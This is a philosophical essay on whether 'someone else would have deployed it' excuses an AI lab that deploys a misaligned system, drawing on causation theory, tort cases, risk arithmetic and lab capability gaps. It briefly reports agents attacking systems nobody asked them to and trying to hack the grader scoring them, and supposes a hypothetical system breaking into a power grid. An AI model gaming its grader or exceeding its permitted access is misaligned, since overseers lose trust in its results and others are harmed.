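# The "someone else would have deployed it" argument and tests of causation

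## What does "someone else would have deployed it" claim?

"Someone else would have done it anyway" is an old defence of taking part in something harmful. People who use it usually admit that it would be better if nobody did the harmful thing. They claim only that their own part changed nothing, because someone else would have played it. The defence comes up in artificial intelligence, where companies compete to build powerful systems. A company that releases a dangerous system can say that a rival would soon have released a similar one.

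In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of an essay first published in English in 1975, the philosopher Jonathan Glover described a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country ought not to do this research but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover pointed out that somebody will also always be willing to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber at Belsen, so if the excuse is good enough for the scientist, it is hard to find a wrong act that it would not cover. Most people refuse to take the excuse seriously in those cases, but Glover thought it very hard to rebut, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

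Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies many of today's AI systems, told the New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (reported in Fortune, 2023).

The version discussed here concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose aims or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a mild example from that year, in which nobody was hurt. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, for no reason connected with their task, and tried to hack into the "grader" that was scoring their work. Deploying a system means putting it to use, either by releasing it to customers or by using it inside the company. Companies race when each rushes its systems for fear that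 another will get ahead. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, though all would do better if all held back. American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

### The premises

Suppose that a company, Lab A, has deployed a misaligned AI system and that a catastrophe has followed. The example simply stipulates the catastrophe. Nothing of the kind has happened, and how likely it is makes a separate subject. Suppose also that enough people survive to ask who should answer for it. Lab A points to its rival, Lab B, and reasons as follows:

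1. If Lab A had held back, Lab B would have deployed a similar system.
2. Lab B's system would have brought about the same catastrophe.
3. So Lab A's deployment made no difference to whether the catastrophe happened.

If premise 1 is true, Lab A is a replaceable developer. Both premises describe events that never happened, so they have to be supported by facts about the two labs, such as how far Lab B lagged behind Lab A and how similar their systems were. Either premise can be false while the other is true. Lab B might have deployed a system that turned out to be harmless, or it might have had an equally dangerous system and not deployed it.

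If both premises hold, line 3 follows, but it concerns only one outcome of Lab A's decision. Glover made this point about his scientist. Even if someone else would take the job, the total consequences of taking it could still be worse than those of refusing. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, and a refusal on principle may help lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues. The person who would have taken the job instead would probably have done neither. Likewise, a lab that holds back can use its staff and money for something else, and other labs will notice its reasons. Glover did not think such side effects always settle the matter, since his scientist might have no influence, a large family to support and little prospect of other work.

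Statements from the AI industry also tend to be weaker than line 3. Glover distinguished the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that it makes an insignificant one, and much of what people in AI have said is of the second kind. In TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025), Hinton guesses that the field might have arrived a week or two later without him. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm as Claude Team Warns Risks Could Spiral*, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that one firm slowing down while the others carried on would do little to reduce the risks. But if Lab B's catastrophe would have come two weeks after Lab A's, then Lab A took two weeks of life from everyone it killed, and any chance of using those weeks to prevent the disaster.

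Glover used an example to answer people who call their share of a harm insignificant. A hundred bandits find a hundred villagers at lunch, each villager with a bowl of a hundred beans, and every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits take all the lunches. Glover concluded that each bandit is answerable for a fraction of the harm, here the equivalent of one lunch. This does not refute Lab A's defence, which is that the catastrophe would have been just as large without Lab A. The bandits' thefts add up, so one fewer bandit would have left more beans in the bowls.

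### What people conclude from the premises

People draw at least three conclusions from line 3: that Lab A did not cause the catastrophe, that Lab A is not morally responsible for it, and that deploying was permissible. Line 3 alone does not establish any of them.

To conclude that Lab A was not a cause, one also needs a view about what a cause is. The usual one is the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the test is correct, line 3 is enough to show that Lab A was not a cause. Someone who rejects the test can accept line 3 and still hold that Lab A's system, which actually did the damage, caused it.

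There are two ways to get from line 3 to the claim that Lab A is not responsible. The first is that Lab A was not a cause, and nobody is responsible for what they did not cause. The second is that nobody is responsible for an outcome they could not have prevented, which would excuse Lab A even if it was a cause. Hinton came close to the second in 2025, when he told TMTPost's interviewer that he did not feel "that guilty" because his choosing other work would not have made much difference. He gave no principle connecting the difference he could have made to how guilty he should feel, and in the same conversation he offered a separate reason, that he had not been very aware of the risks when he did the work. This excuse from ignorance would apply equally if nobody could have replaced him, but it would not apply to a lab that knew its system might be misaligned.

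The claim that Lab A acted permissibly depends on a view about what makes acts wrong. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on Glover's essay, attributes to him the consequentialist view that only consequences matter, so an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. People who think some acts are wrong regardless of what others are about to do will reject this view. Even a consequentialist would want to know about the side effects before accepting that Lab A acted permissibly. We judge causes and responsibility after the event, perhaps with Lab B's records in hand, whereas Lab A has to decide beforehand whether to deploy, with only a forecast of what Lab B will do.

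Ordinary cases show that causing harm, acting wrongly and being to blame are separate matters. A careful driver who hits a child running out from between parked cars causes the injury but is not to blame for it. A man who shoots at his neighbour and misses causes no injury, but he should not have fired. So Lab A may have been wrong to deploy even if it was not a cause, and showing that it was a cause would not be enough to show that it deserves blame.

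### A rival who would have done worse

People often use similar words to claim instead that if they had not built the system, someone worse would have. In the no-difference version of the argument, Lab B's deployment would have been as bad as Lab A's. In the worse-rival version, it would have been worse, either because Lab B's system was more dangerous or because Lab B would have used it for worse purposes.

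The two versions are incompatible as accounts of the same decision. If Lab B would have done more harm, then Lab A's deployment made a difference for the better. Pomona College's notes mention an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams that contains both versions. A captain will shoot twenty villagers unless Jim shoots one of them. Jim's choice makes no difference to the villager he would shoot, since the captain would kill that villager anyway, but it decides whether the other nineteen live. A lab that defends itself on the ground that its rival was worse is in Jim's position, because its reason for acting depends on the act having had an effect.

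The worse-rival version also has its own premise, that Lab A's deployment will either keep Lab B from deploying or make Lab B's system safer. Suppose Lab A's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and Lab B's has a 20% chance. If Lab A's deployment replaces Lab B's, the risk falls from 20% to 10%. If both labs deploy and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Lab A has then added eight percentage points to the risk from Lab B alone, even though Lab A's system is the safer one.

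Leaders of AI companies mostly make the worse-rival claim. Sam Altman made it before he and others founded OpenAI, in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk that appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first."

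In January 2026, Amodei stated something very like premise 1 in *The Adolescence of Technology*: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He added that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he was calling for the industry to slow down, but his reason for building AI at all had not changed. He wrote that not building it forgoes its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That is a claim about who ends up with the technology, and it makes sense only if he thinks it matters who develops it.

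*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) is even further from the no-difference version. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers do, and he helped to found Anthropic because he believed a careful company could leave the world at less risk than it would be without the company. He calls the means a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Recruits who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He denies that the phrase means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. So this part of his case depends less on Lab A taking Lab B's place than on Lab A changing how Lab B behaves. But he also still argues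 for taking another developer's place, insisting that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Two of his qualifications matter for Lab A. He admits that a company in the lead, where it can best influence its rivals, also speeds up the whole field. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He argues for taking part in AI development, but he does not offer that argument as a reason to deploy a system known to be misaligned. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks are more relevant to that decision, because both make some allowance for what competitors do.

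Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, a few days before the first of the two *Pace the Frontier* essays came out. He attributed the worse-rival reasoning to his former colleagues and objected to it. In his resignation thread, quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he wrote that they "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that he told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. That is a fair worry about any lab that assesses its own rivals. Two labs may well each believe that the other's system would be worse. If each deploys to forestall the other, both systems are deployed, and at least one lab is wrong about whose is worse.

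### Labs A and B in three forms

The premises leave open what Lab B was doing when Lab A deployed. Theories of causation give different answers depending on how Lab B became irrelevant or redundant, so the example comes in three forms.

In the simultaneous case, Labs A and B both deploy. Either system alone would be enough to cause the catastrophe, and the two cause it together. Similarly, suppose two campers on opposite sides of a wood each let a fire get out of control. The fires meet and together burn down a cabin that either fire alone would have destroyed.

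In late preemption, both labs again deploy, but Lab A's system causes the catastrophe before Lab B's can. Similarly, suppose two children throw stones at a bottle. One stone arrives first and shatters it, and the other, just as well aimed, passes through the place where the bottle had been. Philosophers call it preemption when one potential cause forestalls another, and this kind is "late" because the second stone is already in the air when the first one hits.

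In the standby case, Lab A deploys, so Lab B does not, though it would have if Lab A had held back. Philosophers call this early preemption. Lab B is like an understudy who has learned the part and is waiting in the theatre. If the lead had fallen ill, the understudy would have gone on and the audience would have seen the same play. But the lead is well and performs, so the understudy does not.

All three are cases of overdetermination, meaning that more than one actual or potential cause would have been enough to produce the outcome. In all three, the catastrophe would have happened without Lab A, so line 3 is true. But they differ in what Lab B's system does: it does damage in the simultaneous case, runs without doing damage in the late preemption case, and never runs in the standby case.

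Taken literally, "someone else would have deployed it" describes only the standby case. In the other two cases, Lab A ought to say that someone else did deploy it. The difference affects what anyone could prove, because if Lab B deployed a system, investigators can study it and work out what that system would have done. If Lab B didn't deploy, they have to use its plans, its unfinished models and what its managers said at the time to reconstruct a decision it never had to make.

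The standby case is also the only one in which Lab A's deployment prevents the release of a worse system. The worse-rival version of the argument therefore applies most naturally to this case, at least when it claims that Lab A took Lab B's place. The standby case may not be the most common one in practice. If leading the field also speeds it up, as Amodei concedes, then a release by Lab A is as likely to hasten Lab B's release as to prevent it.

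## Why does the but-for test clear every developer in a race?

Courts usually rely on the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, describes the steps in a negligence claim. The court identifies the injury and the careless conduct, then imagines that the defendant had been just careful enough, with everything else unchanged, and asks whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian but could not have stopped in time even at a safe speed, the speeding did not cause the injury.

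People reason in much the same way outside court. "Did I wake you?" means roughly "Would you have gone on sleeping if I hadn't dropped my shoe?" Robertson thinks we ask whether something was needed when we look back for a cause, and whether something is enough when we predict, as when a driver wonders if the fuel in the tank will last to the next petrol station.

Lawyers also like the test because it is strict and fairly easy to apply. West points out in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* that judges seldom disagree about whether a loss would have happened anyway. He gives the example of a steel erector who fell to his death after his employers failed to supply a safety belt. The court held that this failure did not cause the death, because he would not have worn a belt if given one.

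### Running the test on the two labs

To apply the test to Lab A, we must decide what Lab A would have done instead of deploying its misaligned system. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, illustrate this general difficulty with a driver ten miles an hour over the limit, who might otherwise have driven more slowly or been playing golf. Lab A might have held back or deployed a system it had made safe. In the standby case, the choice can change the result. If Lab A had released a safe system on the same day, Lab B might have stayed out, as it actually did, and there would have been no catastrophe.

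The "someone else" argument relies on comparing Lab A's decision to deploy with holding back. Lab A needs a reason for choosing that comparison. Suppose it has one, for instance that it could not have made its system safe before Lab B was ready.

In the simultaneous case, Lab B's system would still have caused the catastrophe if Lab A hadn't deployed, and vice versa. Neither deployment was necessary, so under the but-for test neither was a cause. The test gives the same result for late preemption, except that without Lab A's deployment the catastrophe would have happened a little later.

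In the standby case, Lab B deployed nothing, so we can take away only its readiness to deploy. Taking that away makes no difference, because Lab A's system was the one that ran. If we take away Lab A's deployment instead, Lab B deploys. Lab B stayed out because Lab A deployed, so we can't hold its staying out fixed when we take away Lab A's deployment.

| | Without Lab A | Without Lab B | Without either |
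|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous case | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Late preemption | Catastrophe, slightly later | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Standby case | Catastrophe, from Lab B's system | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

So no single lab counts as a cause under any of the three forms of the test, although the catastrophe would not have happened if both labs had been absent. Each additional reckless lab strengthens the others' defence. If five labs each had a system that could cause the catastrophe and would have deployed it, all five would have to be absent to prevent it.

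Courts have occasionally accepted this sort of result. Robertson describes a 1928 case, *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, in which a company rented out a car with no brakes and the driver ran into someone without trying to brake. Pressing the pedal would have done nothing, and working brakes would not have helped because the driver never pressed it. The injured person had sued only the company, and the court cleared it on reasoning that would also have cleared the driver.

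A few theorists accept the result too. Wright and Puppe report that the legal scholar Friedrich Toepel denies that either of two simultaneous, individually sufficient causes is a cause. He suspects that a close enough look would usually show that one of them reached the victim first. Wright and Puppe answer with causes that combine before they reach the victim. If two fires merge on the way to a house, for example, neither reaches it first, however closely one looks.

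### The two fires

American courts also came to confront the problem through cases about merging fires. Jacob Anderson claimed that a locomotive started a fire in a bog near his land in August 1918. He said it smouldered until 12 October, then flared up and burned his property shortly before one of the great fires that swept north-eastern Minnesota that day reached it. The railway replied that other fires, of unknown origin, had been burning to the west and north-west. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict of $2,162.83 for Anderson in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co.* (1920). It held that a railway could not escape liability by showing that its fire had joined one for which nobody was responsible, provided that its own fire was "a material element" in the destruction.

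The case was more complicated than this rule suggests. The rule covers fires that combined, but Anderson's own account describes late preemption, since the bog fire had burned his property before the great fire got there. He also had evidence that the railway had started some of the other fires. The railway's liability did not depend on carelessness, because a state statute made railways practically insurers against fires from their engines. The phrase "material element" also gives no way of telling which fires qualify. Wright and Puppe complain that such phrases only label an unexplained conclusion.

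In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway Company*, sparks from a locomotive started a fire north-east of the plaintiff's property, and a second fire of unknown origin came from the north-west. The two met 940 feet north of the property and burned it, though either would have burned it alone. Owen (1927), writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, held the railway liable for the entire loss. He reasoned that nobody could divide the damage between the fires, and that if each of two wrongdoers could plead the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape and the innocent victim would bear the loss. He declined to follow an earlier Wisconsin decision, the *Cook* case, which had freed a railway because nobody had identified who started the other fire.

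Owen allowed for exceptions. He did not object to the doctrine that excuses a wrongdoer whose fire joins one of natural origin, such as a fire started by lightning. He also thought that a forest fire might be so much larger than the fire it joined that only the larger one counted. But the railway had to prove that an exception of this kind applied, and it had not tried. The north-western fire was small and only a day old, and Owen thought it "morally certain" that some human agency had set it.

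The remark about lightning in *Kingston* concerns when a defendant may use the excuse that the damage would have happened anyway. It would be awkward as a statement about what a cause is. A fire started by lightning burns a house in the same way as a fire started by a person, so whether the railway's fire helped to burn the property cannot depend on how the other fire began. Owen called each fire a proximate cause, meaning a cause closely enough connected to the loss for liability. He then wrote that a wrongdoer is sometimes not responsible for damage that would have happened anyway, even though his act was a proximate cause of it. Wright and Puppe likewise treat the plea that the victim would have been no worse off as a possible limit on legal responsibility, and say that people often confuse it with the but-for test.

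Lab B, unlike lightning, is a responsible agent, so on Owen's reasoning Lab A could not use Lab B's deployment as an excuse in the simultaneous case. (Later courts and the American Law Institute's *Restatement* have developed these rules further.) But Owen took it as settled that both fires had burned the property, so he did not need a test that would also cover the standby case, which is like a case where the second fire was never lit.

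Robertson quotes the legal scholar Wex Malone, who explains that people refuse to clear the railway because they can see that its fire took part in the burning and do not need to deduce this from what would have happened otherwise. Malone described this as drama triumphing over the syllogism. He seems right about how people react to fires, but an investigator working from the logs of two AI systems may have little drama to go on, so someone has to define what counts as taking part.

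### Describing the catastrophe in more detail

One way to rescue the but-for test is to describe the outcome more specifically. Suppose Lab A's system caused the catastrophe on 3 March, and Lab B's would have caused a similar one on 5 March. Without Lab A there would still have been a catastrophe, but not the one that Lab A's system caused on 3 March. Lab A now counts as a cause in the late preemption and standby cases, and Lab B does not. In the simultaneous case, a catastrophe that two systems produce together probably differs in some detail from one that either would have produced alone, so both labs count as causes. Most people would want these answers.

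Sometimes this way of thinking is clearly correct. *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2000) gives the example of the outlaw Ned Kelly, who would have died eventually if nobody had hanged him. That would have been a different death, and the hanging caused the one he actually died. But it is often unclear how much events must differ to count as separate events. If a singer has laryngitis, we can say that the organisers should have postponed the performance or that they should have cancelled it and scheduled another, and both describe the same change of plan.

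David Lewis, the philosopher who did most to develop theories of causation based on what would otherwise have happened, thought that very detailed descriptions create more trouble than they remove. In the postscripts to his paper *Causation*, Lewis (1986) calls an event fragile if it could not have happened at another time or in another manner. Suppose a firing squad of eight kills someone. If the death is extremely fragile, it depends on each bullet, because seven bullets would have killed the victim in a very slightly different way. But suppose a ninth soldier did not shoot. Nine bullets would also have made the death slightly different, so by the same reasoning it depended on his not shooting, and he caused it just as much as the men who fired.

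The same thing happens with labs. Suppose that Lab C also had a dangerous system and decided not to deploy it. If it had deployed the system, the catastrophe would have gone a little differently. So if we describe the catastrophe in enough detail, Lab C's restraint was one of its causes under the but-for test.

Lewis's objection does not depend on omissions. A man eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison and slightly delays his death, so the dinner is a cause of his death if we describe the death precisely enough. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose sick day delayed Lab A's launch by an afternoon was a cause of the catastrophe.

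Describing the outcome in fine detail does not even rule out Lab B as a cause. In Lewis's example of the two stones, the stone that arrives too late exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the one that breaks the bottle, which slightly changes how the bottle breaks. If Lab B's system slowed down a network that Lab A's system was using, even by a fraction of a second, then Lab B was a cause in the late preemption case too. Lewis wrote in 1986 that avoiding such results would require a double standard, strict when we want to show that the death depended on the bullet and lenient when we want to dismiss the dinner. He thought that nobody had yet begun to explain how such a standard would work.

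By 2000 Lewis preferred a version that asks how far an act influences whether, when and how the outcome happens, rather than whether the outcome would have been a different event. A stone that breaks the bottle usually influences the breaking far more than one that arrives late, and we can ignore negligible influences as we ignore a little dust when we call a box empty. This gives the right answer if Lab A's catastrophe came months before Lab B's would have. But if the two labs released near-copies of the same system minutes apart, Lab A's influence might be no larger than some of the influences we want to ignore. Lewis saw this problem and replied that the stone that breaks the bottle may still make more difference than the late one. Perhaps it usually does, but it seems odd to have to compare such tiny differences when we already know whose system did the damage. Whether bringing a disaster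 forward by minutes or months matters morally is a separate question.

Some philosophers still defend extreme fragility. Patrick Williamson has proposed it as a solution to late preemption. In *A Critical Reply to Williamson's "Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality"*, Zolotarev (2026) responds by defending Lewis's objection about spurious causes.

Wright and Puppe have a different objection, to the words "by this system". We can know the date of a catastrophe without knowing what caused it, but to say that Lab A's system brought it about, we must already have the answer that the test was supposed to give. They point out that the same method would make anything a cause. If we describe an injury as one suffered by a man in a hat, then his wearing the hat becomes necessary for it. Without the words "by this system", only the date and similar details remain, and these may not distinguish Lab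 A's catastrophe from Lab B's, since both could have happened on the same day.

### Testing the labs together

Another repair keeps the description of the catastrophe and applies the test to Labs A and B as a group. If both were removed, there would have been no catastrophe in any of the three forms, so the group passes. German lawyers have a rule of this kind, called the formula of alternatives. Under this rule, each of several conditions is a cause if the outcome would still occur with any one of them removed, but not with all of them removed.

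As it stands, the formula counts far too many things as causes. If a bakery is added to the group, removing Lab A, Lab B or the bakery alone would not prevent the catastrophe, but removing all three would, so the bakery counts as a cause. To exclude it, the group must be the smallest one that passes, meaning one that would no longer pass if any member were left out. The two labs still pass without the bakery, so the bakery does not belong. Without Lab A, the rest of the group does not pass, because Lab A alone would have been enough to cause the catastrophe.

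There can be more than one smallest group whose removal would have prevented the harm. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case that Robertson discusses, twenty-six mill owners had each let a trivial amount of pollution into a creek, and together they had ruined it. If twenty mills would have been enough to ruin it, saving the creek would have required removing seven. Any seven would do, which makes 657,800 possible groups. Each mill belongs to many of these groups, but no mill belongs to all of them. The court treated the owners as though they had acted together, partly because each knew what the others were doing. Racing labs usually know what the others are doing too, although they are competing.

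The more serious difficulty is that the group test doesn't show what each member did. Labs A and B are the smallest group that passes whether Lab B's system did damage, ran harmlessly or never ran. In each case we can truthfully say that the labs together brought about the catastrophe, but someone deciding what to say about Lab B needs to know which of these happened.

There are two ways to get from the group to its members, and neither works. Wright and Puppe report that the philosopher J. L. Mackie counted the group as a cause but denied that any individual member was one, which clears Lab A again. Others count every member as a cause. That includes Lab A, but it also includes Lab B in the standby case, where it was only ready to deploy. Wright and Puppe mention someone who drinks a fatal dose of poison and is beheaded before it can work. The poisoner and the axeman pass the test as a group,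 though neither passes alone, so counting every member would make the poisoner a cause of the death even though the beheading killed the victim.

### Tracing what happened

Lewis could also count Lab A as a cause in the standby case by looking for a step between the deployment and the catastrophe. Suppose that Lab A deploys on Monday, and Lab B cancels its own launch and disbands the team on Tuesday. On Friday Lab A's system breaks into a power grid, and on Saturday the catastrophe follows. The catastrophe would not have happened without the break-in, because Lab B was out of the race by then, and the break-in would not have happened without the deployment. Each step depends on the one before, and for Lewis that is enough to make the deployment a cause, even though the catastrophe would have happened without it. When we imagine Friday without the break-in, we have to leave Monday as it was,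 because if Lab A had never deployed, Lab B would still be in the race.

This works only if Lab B could no longer have launched. A company that has cancelled a launch can often revive it, and if Lab B could have been ready again within a fortnight, then without Friday's break-in the catastrophe would only have been delayed. We would again have to ask how much delay makes it a different catastrophe. In late preemption there may be no suitable step, because Lab B's system keeps running until the catastrophe happens. The simultaneous case has none either. Wright and Puppe make this criticism of Lewis's method, and add that anyone who follows the steps in this way has already given up the but-for test.

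A better test should count Lab A as a cause in all three forms, because its system did some or all of the damage in each. It should count Lab B only in the simultaneous form, because Lab B's system did no damage in the other two.

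## Would a rival's deployment have brought the same harm?

So far we have stipulated that Lab B's system is as dangerous as Lab A's. Anyone who makes the argument about real companies has to show this, but most people just assume it. Before deploying, Lab A can only estimate the chance that its own system will cause a catastrophe and the chance that Lab B would deploy if Lab A didn't.

### The risk Lab A adds

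Let p(A) be the chance that Lab A's system causes a catastrophe if Lab A deploys it, p(B) the same chance for Lab B's system, and q the chance that Lab B deploys if Lab A holds back. In the standby case, Lab A's deployment keeps Lab B out, so the risk is p(A). If Lab A holds back, there is a catastrophe only if Lab B deploys and its system then goes wrong, and the chance of that is q × p(B). The risk that Lab A adds is the difference:

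p(A) − q × p(B)

Lab A made no difference to the risk only if this is zero. That happens if Lab B is certain to deploy a system exactly as dangerous as Lab A's, or if Lab B's system is more dangerous by just enough to offset the chance that Lab B doesn't deploy.

| p(A) | p(B) | q | Lab A adds, if deploying keeps Lab B out | Lab A adds, if Lab B's decision is unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9 | 1 point | 9.1 points |
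| 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 5 points | 9.5 points |
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 | −8 points | 8.2 points |

In the first row, if Lab A held back, the risk would still be 0.9 × 10%, or 9%, so deploying adds one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, even one point means eighty million expected deaths. In the second row, Lab B has a 50% chance of staying out, so deploying adds five points. The third row is the earlier example of a more dangerous rival, now with a 10% chance that Lab B stays out. In that case, deploying lowers the risk from 18% to 10%.

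In the last column, Lab B deploys with probability q whether or not Lab A does, so Lab A's deployment no longer keeps Lab B out. If the two systems fail independently, Lab A adds between eight and ten points in every row.

The formula also leaves out other rivals. If there are several, q has to be the chance that at least one deploys. If four rivals each have an even chance of deploying and decide independently, q is about 0.94. But they probably wouldn't decide independently, because a scandal or a new law that stopped one would tend to stop the others.

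The comparison also leaves out benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and a lab might weigh such cures against the risk it adds. But if Lab B would have deployed a similar system in Lab A's place, that system would have brought most of the cures too. If Lab A discounts the harm because Lab B would have caused it anyway, it should discount the benefits for the same reason.

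### The same risk or the same catastrophe

Two systems can be equally dangerous but fail in different circumstances. Suppose Lab A's and Lab B's systems each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed, and Lab B has a 90% chance of deploying if Lab A does not. Lab A's deployment then raises the risk by only one percentage point, from 9% (0.9 × 10%) to 10%. Now suppose Lab A's system causes a catastrophe because of a mistake peculiar to its training data, unrelated to anything that could make Lab B's system fail. The chance that Lab B would have deployed and caused a catastrophe is still 9%, so it is 91% likely that none would have happened if Lab A had not deployed.

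These figures are consistent. Before anyone deploys, there is a 9.1% chance that Lab A's system would fail where Lab B's would have caused no catastrophe, and an 8.1% chance of the reverse, so the forecast risk is only one percentage point higher if Lab A deploys. Once Lab A's system has failed, the second possibility is ruled out and can't offset the harm to the victims.

Now suppose that both labs use the same flawed training method, which produces a dangerous system in one world out of ten, whoever uses it. If Lab A's system has failed, Lab B's would also have failed if deployed, and there is a 90% chance that Lab B would have deployed it. Premise 2 is therefore much easier to defend when a failure is typical of the whole industry. An investigator could examine Lab B's unfinished system for the same fault. General statements that rivals are "just as reckless" support only the claim about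 risk.

### A catastrophe brought forward

Suppose Lab B was certain to deploy, and its system was certain to kill everyone six months after Lab A's did. The harm would still not have been the same. About eight billion people each lose half a year of life (a little less for those who would have died in the meantime), or about four billion years in total. Killing eighty million people who each had fifty years left would take away as many years of life. People lose those six months whether or not the later catastrophe would have been a different event, the puzzle that troubled Lewis.

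If the rival's catastrophe was not quite certain, the six months before it may matter more as a chance to prevent it than as extra months of life. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance that someone discovers the flaw and persuades both labs to fix it, which comes to about 11% over six months. An 11% chance of saving eight billion people, with an average of forty years left, is worth about 36 billion years of life, nine times the loss from the earlier date alone. The 2% is invented, but even a quarter of a percent a month would outweigh the loss of six months of life.

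Lab A could reply that the six months might have been wasted, or might even have increased the risk, if both labs had spent them making their systems more powerful. That is possible and would raise p(B), but Lab A would have to argue for it separately.

### How far behind are the rivals?

The size of this loss depends on how soon a rival could have replaced Lab A. The gaps between the leading American companies are short. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A Google model released in early September had scored only 157. By November, two newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI topped the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and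 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

One can convert points into time by checking when the leaders passed an earlier score. Replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, forum user StanislavKrym notes that an OpenAI model first exceeded 162 on 23 April. The leaders therefore needed about six months to gain the next seven points. At that rate, Google's three-point gap corresponded to roughly two and a half months.

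Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind, though how far depends on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and counted the days between a publicly available proprietary model first matching each open-weight model's score and that model's weights becoming public. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162, which puts it about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with closed models from six to seven months earlier. The cybersecurity gap may be more relevant for a misaligned system that does harm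 by breaking into other computers, but Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cyber scores rest on only a few tests.

Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. So Lab B may have an unreleased system as good as Lab A's, or Lab A may be further ahead than outsiders can see.

These gaps show how soon Lab B could have deployed a system of similar ability, but not whether it would have deployed one it knew to be misaligned, and they contain no information about p(B). A rival two months behind might spend four months on testing. The case is different once someone has published a dangerous model's weights, because thousands of people can then use the model and nobody can recall it.

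A value for q is also meaningless without a period. Abu Baker argues that the American companies could slow down for, say, a month without losing their lead to China, so at first only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to coordinate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead. Both can be right, because the chance that a Chinese rival overtakes within a month could be low even if the chance that it does so within five years is very high.

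### Rivals who depend on the leader

A rival may follow closely because the leader helped it, so a short gap doesn't necessarily show that the leader is replaceable. OpenAI's release of its reasoning model o1 in 2024 showed other companies that training a model to reason at length before answering was worth the money. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its own reasoning model, R1, a few months later. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the first proprietary model to match it, but that gap doesn't measure how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had never shown that the method worked.

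A more direct form of help is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models in this way.

The more distillation matters, the more the gap should widen when American companies make their models harder to distil. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) believes that this has begun to happen, but gives no figures. Raschka's figures for one Chinese developer show the gap narrowing, from 95 days at the release of Kimi K3 to 64 days at the release of its successor, K3.1 Pro. Two releases are weak evidence, though.

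If rivals are so close behind largely because of distillation, the leading labs are less replaceable than they look. Suppose that Lab B would deploy with probability 0.9 because it could train on Lab A's earlier models, but with probability 0.5 if Lab A had never released them. With the first figure, Lab A's latest deployment adds one point of risk, while its whole course of conduct adds five with the second. Both calculations are correct, since they concern different decisions. Lab A can truthfully say that Lab B would probably have deployed anyway, even though Lab A's own earlier releases made that more likely.

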